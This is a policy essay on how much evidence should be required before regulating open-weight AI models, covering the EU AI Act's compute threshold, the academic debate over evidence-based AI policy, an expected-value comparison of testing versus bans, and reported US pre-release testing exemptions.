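The European Union's AI Act can impose duties on a developer before any study shows that its model causes harm. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model and its safeguards, including with simulated attacks. It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless their model is in this category.

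The training compute threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 was ten times higher than the European Union's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fell below the Californian threshold, but its training compute was nearly four times the European threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the European threshold can try to persuade the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, so the burden of proof starts with the developer.

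Smaller models can also fall under these rules. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. They do not need a trial with hundreds of participants to do this. The Commission can then investigate and decide whether to place the model in the stricter category.

The Commission needs more than a compute figure to take stronger measures. If its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", it can ask the developer to reduce a particular risk. It can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. A recall would do little about copies of an open model on private computers, so the duties that apply before release matter most for open weights.

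Anyone who cites the Act as a model should check its current text. In September, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Brussels had just agreed to thin out a similar set of requirements.

### The case for demanding evidence

Rishi Bommasani, who co-led the marginal risk paper, has also led the academic case for evidence-based AI policy. In a 2024 essay, he and 16 colleagues argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures. They developed the argument in a 2025 *Science* article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, which argues that evidence should guide policy and that policy should also produce evidence, for instance by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

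A permanent ban on open weights in 2023 would have been based on an hour-long classroom exercise, a few demonstrations that a model's refusals are easy to remove, and forecasts. It would have burdened researchers and small companies to stop models that, as far as anyone has shown, did little harm in biology.

But this standard is incomplete for open weights. It requires justification for a restriction, which a legislature can repeal, but not for a release, which is permanent. If irreversible decisions need better evidence than reversible ones, releasing an unusually capable model needs good evidence too.

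Some people who ask for evidence also demand more of it from their opponents than from themselves. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz argued in December 2024 that lawmakers should leave the existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risks, a year after he made his unsourced claim to senators about black boxes.

### The case against waiting for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that legislators who wait for proof may never get it, because companies disclose what suits them, some harms are much harder to measure than others, and there is no data on accidents that have never happened. They compare AI with tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies called for more research to delay regulation, and quote a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction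 and delay".

The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks. By the mid-1960s there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry was denying it. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that open models helped people carry out biological attacks, so a request for more research could be reasonable even if the same words could have been an excuse from a tobacco company.

Casper and colleagues also use the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth, to show that a good record can mislead. It can, but the disaster shows the danger of ignoring evidence more than the danger of waiting for it, because engineers at the company that made the boosters had warned against the launch and managers overruled them.

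False alarms also matter when deciding how much evidence a policy needs. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model in stages over nine months and said at the end that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show that the caution was foolish, since a nine-month delay did little harm, but a permanent ban for the same reason would have been a mistake.

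Casper and colleagues make a stronger case about conflicts of interest. They found that five of the 2024 essay's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta and Databricks. A later note said that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" but did not name the companies. This is a serious failure of disclosure in an article about policy, but it doesn't refute the essay's argument, and most of the authors had no such ties.

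The evidence that industry distorts the research reaching regulators is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite a study that found opponents of US tobacco rules relied more on unreviewed sources and sources with conflicts of interest than supporters did. But in their own study of comments about AI, businesses did not overwhelm agencies with technical material, and they supplied less evidence than other groups after controlling for comment length. Tran and colleagues found little sign that public comments alone let companies control what regulators know. Companies may still have influence through private meetings and research funding, which the study did not measure.

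### Rules that produce evidence

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to label nutrition is a process rule. They accept that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because governments get the evidence by requiring developers to test their models and report the results.

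They list 15 such policies, including registering large models, commissioning independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute that studies AI.

Several of the 15 policies would work less well for open models. A developer can't report on how people use private copies, and its shutdown procedure covers only the computers it controls. People who have the weights may also be able to remove a system that labels the model's output as AI-generated. Testing and registration don't have these problems if they take place before release.

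Casper and colleagues also defend using training compute to decide which developers have to report. They concede that compute is a poor measure of danger, but argue that a mistake would only mean some unnecessary paperwork, a burden they call "practically negligible" but do not estimate. The burden is probably small for a company that can afford to train a model above the EU threshold, but if a legislature set the threshold too low, the same duties could stop a university laboratory from releasing anything.

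The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 calls the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. Yoshua Bengio led the report, and 96 experts contributed. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains that they did not restrict themselves to peer-reviewed work. They chose sources for their originality and impact, and for how openly the authors described their methods and limitations.

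Bengio and colleagues describe two ways to make the dilemma less severe. Governments can agree in advance on measures that take effect when a warning sign appears, or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. The first works only if enough time passes between the warning and the harm. If a legislature had started drafting a bill when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it would probably still have been holding hearings when Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3.

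### A worked decision

Some simple arithmetic shows why the amount of evidence a policy needs depends on what the policy costs. Suppose a restriction costs 1 unit, which could stand for a billion dollars of delayed products, and would prevent a harm of 200 units. If *p* is the probability that the harm would otherwise happen, the restriction pays on average when:

*p* × 200 > 1, so *p* > 0.5%

A restriction that costs 20 units is worthwhile only if the probability is above 10%, and one that costs 100 units only if it is above 50%. Given the same evidence, a legislator can therefore consistently support a short delay for testing and oppose a ban.

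A weak study can change whether the cheap measure is justified. Suppose a legislator starts with a 0.3% probability that the danger is real, and a small study produces a worrying result that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The probability then roughly doubles, to 0.6%, which is high enough to justify the measure that costs 1 unit but far too low to justify the one that costs 20. A result 50 times as likely if the danger is real would raise the probability from 0.3% to about 13%, which would justify both.

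Reassuring studies work the same way. If the legislator at 0.6% then hears that a trial with 25 people per group found no significant difference, the probability falls only to about 0.52%, and the cheap measure still pays. The same result from a trial with 200 people per group would lower it to about 0.13%, and the measure would no longer be worth its cost. (These figures treat the danger as a doubling of people's success rate, which the larger trial has an 80% chance of detecting.)

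A delay is also more valuable if somebody uses it to learn something. Suppose the government can allow a release at once, ban it permanently at a cost of 20 units, or delay it for a test at a cost of 1 unit. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and the government permanently blocks every model that fails. The expected cost of testing first is:

1 + (0.2 × *p* × 200) + 20 × (0.8 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*))

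The table compares the expected losses, which consist of the delay, the harm from dangerous models that pass, and the lost benefits of models that fail.

| Probability that the model would cause the harm | Release at once | Test first | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 5% | 10 | 4.8 | 20 |
| 50% | 100 | 29.5 | 20 |

With these numbers, testing first has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between about 1.4% and 33%. People who disagree sharply about the danger could therefore still agree on a test. The range depends on how good the test is, and a bad enough test would not be worth the delay.

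Releasing a model's weights is permanent, but if a dangerous closed model passes the test, its developer can still switch it off later. Khawam describes a case from June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The restriction on Fable had ended by early August. The government could impose that restriction and then lift it because the weights were on Anthropic's servers.

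Lifting a ban does not undo all the losses it caused. Customers who have moved to a Chinese model may not come back, and a start-up that closed will not reopen. Bans can also last longer than the reasons for them, because repeal requires enough votes. "Reversible" therefore means only that a government can prevent further losses.

The arithmetic also depends on the restriction working. If a foreign developer will soon release an equally capable model, an American ban may prevent only a tenth of the harm. The benefit then falls from 200 units to 20, and even the cheap measure is worthwhile only if the probability is above 5%. This is the marginal risk question again, and a good reason to ask anyone proposing a restriction which models it would leave available.

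A witness can also abuse this reasoning by claiming an enormous harm. If the harm is 200 million units instead of 200, a chance of one in 200 million would justify the cheap restriction, and no experiment could rule out a chance that small. Opponents of the restriction could do the same by claiming an enormous benefit from diseases that open models might help cure. Legislators should therefore ask for evidence about the size of the harms and benefits as well as their probability. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance told lawmakers that open models lower the cost of AI across industries. A figure for those savings would help lawmakers judge what a restriction would cost.

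### The standard in Washington

Current federal policy on open weights puts the burden of proof on the government. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than NTIA's advice to monitor by leaving release decisions to developers without setting a level of danger at which that would change.

For the most capable closed models, the administration has since moved towards testing before release. Under an order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency runs classified tests of models' cyber abilities, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). The process is voluntary, and The Washington Times (2026) reported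 that, under its own terms, the order cannot be read as a licensing requirement.

Officials discussed the details with AI companies on 4 August, and reports soon appeared that open-weight models would be exempt. Three news organisations cited their own sources:

- Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the discussions.
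- Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal article, cited people familiar with the matter. They said that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would go through the tests.
- Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three people who had spoken to Politico.

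Two other outlets repeated the news without adding independent confirmation. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote that the models were "reportedly" exempt, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) attributed the news to people who had spoken to American media. Even the three original reports may share sources, because they concern the same discussions. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so readers could not check the reports against it.

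The exemption is from voluntary testing before release, though Xinhua adds that open models might have to go through that process later if their abilities improve sharply. The Reuters headline is also easy to misread as meaning that the government had stopped testing open models altogether, but CAISI published its evaluation of GLM-5.3 six weeks later.

If the reports are right, the policy does the opposite of what the worked example supports. A test before release is most valuable for an open model, because nobody can switch the model off afterwards, yet the administration would exempt open models and test the ones that companies can switch off.

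One argument for the exemption is that the best American open models trail the closed ones, so tests of closed models may give early warning of what open models will be able to do. Another is that testing could slow American developers while Chinese rivals publish freely. But the first argument supports a threshold based on ability rather than an exemption based on how developers distribute their models. Weak open models would fall below that threshold anyway, and officials would need to test a strong one.

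Policy may change again, because in September OpenAI asked Congress to require safety evaluations before deployment, which would shift more of the burden to developers. Stanciuc warns that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. A large closed developer can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than a small open one, so legislators should ask for an estimate of what each would pay.

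### Proposals for a shared expert body

All of these approaches need someone both sides trust to judge the evidence. CAISI does much of this work for the US government, but its independence is in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name. Its results may be as sound as before, but outsiders now have more reason to ask who decides which results are published.

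Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, organise efforts to reach scientific agreement on AI policy. He argues that many researchers produce evidence and that the International AI Safety Report summarises it well, but that there is no established process for working out what experts agree on. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and it has a strong reputation among scientists.

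Its disadvantage is that AI companies help fund the conference. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers there in 2023. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this, as they do when the conference reviews papers. But a reviewer usually has little to gain from one paper, whereas a statement about open weights could affect an employer's whole business.

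He takes his model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose experts are nominated by governments and organisations. The experts don't vote. They discuss the evidence until they agree, and record any disagreements they can't resolve. They also use standard terms for probability, so "likely" in an IPCC report means a probability of at least 66%. Such a scale would have made Dario Amodei's 2023 forecast of a "substantial risk" much easier to check.

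The IPCC is much too slow to copy exactly. It has produced six main reports in 37 years, while the best open-weight model changes every few months. The UN has also created a scientific panel on AI, but Bommasani thought its role was still unclear when he finished his paper. A body advising on particular releases would need a small standing group that could publish short assessments within days, as UK AISI and CAISI did for Kimi K3.

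Such a body could also agree on thresholds before anyone knows which side the results will favour. For example, a trial might compare novices using an open model without refusals to novices using closed models with their normal safeguards. If the open-model group's success rate were at least ten percentage points higher, developers could be required to delay the next, more capable open model for testing. If the gap were smaller, and the trial had enough participants to measure it precisely, the decision could be left to the developer.
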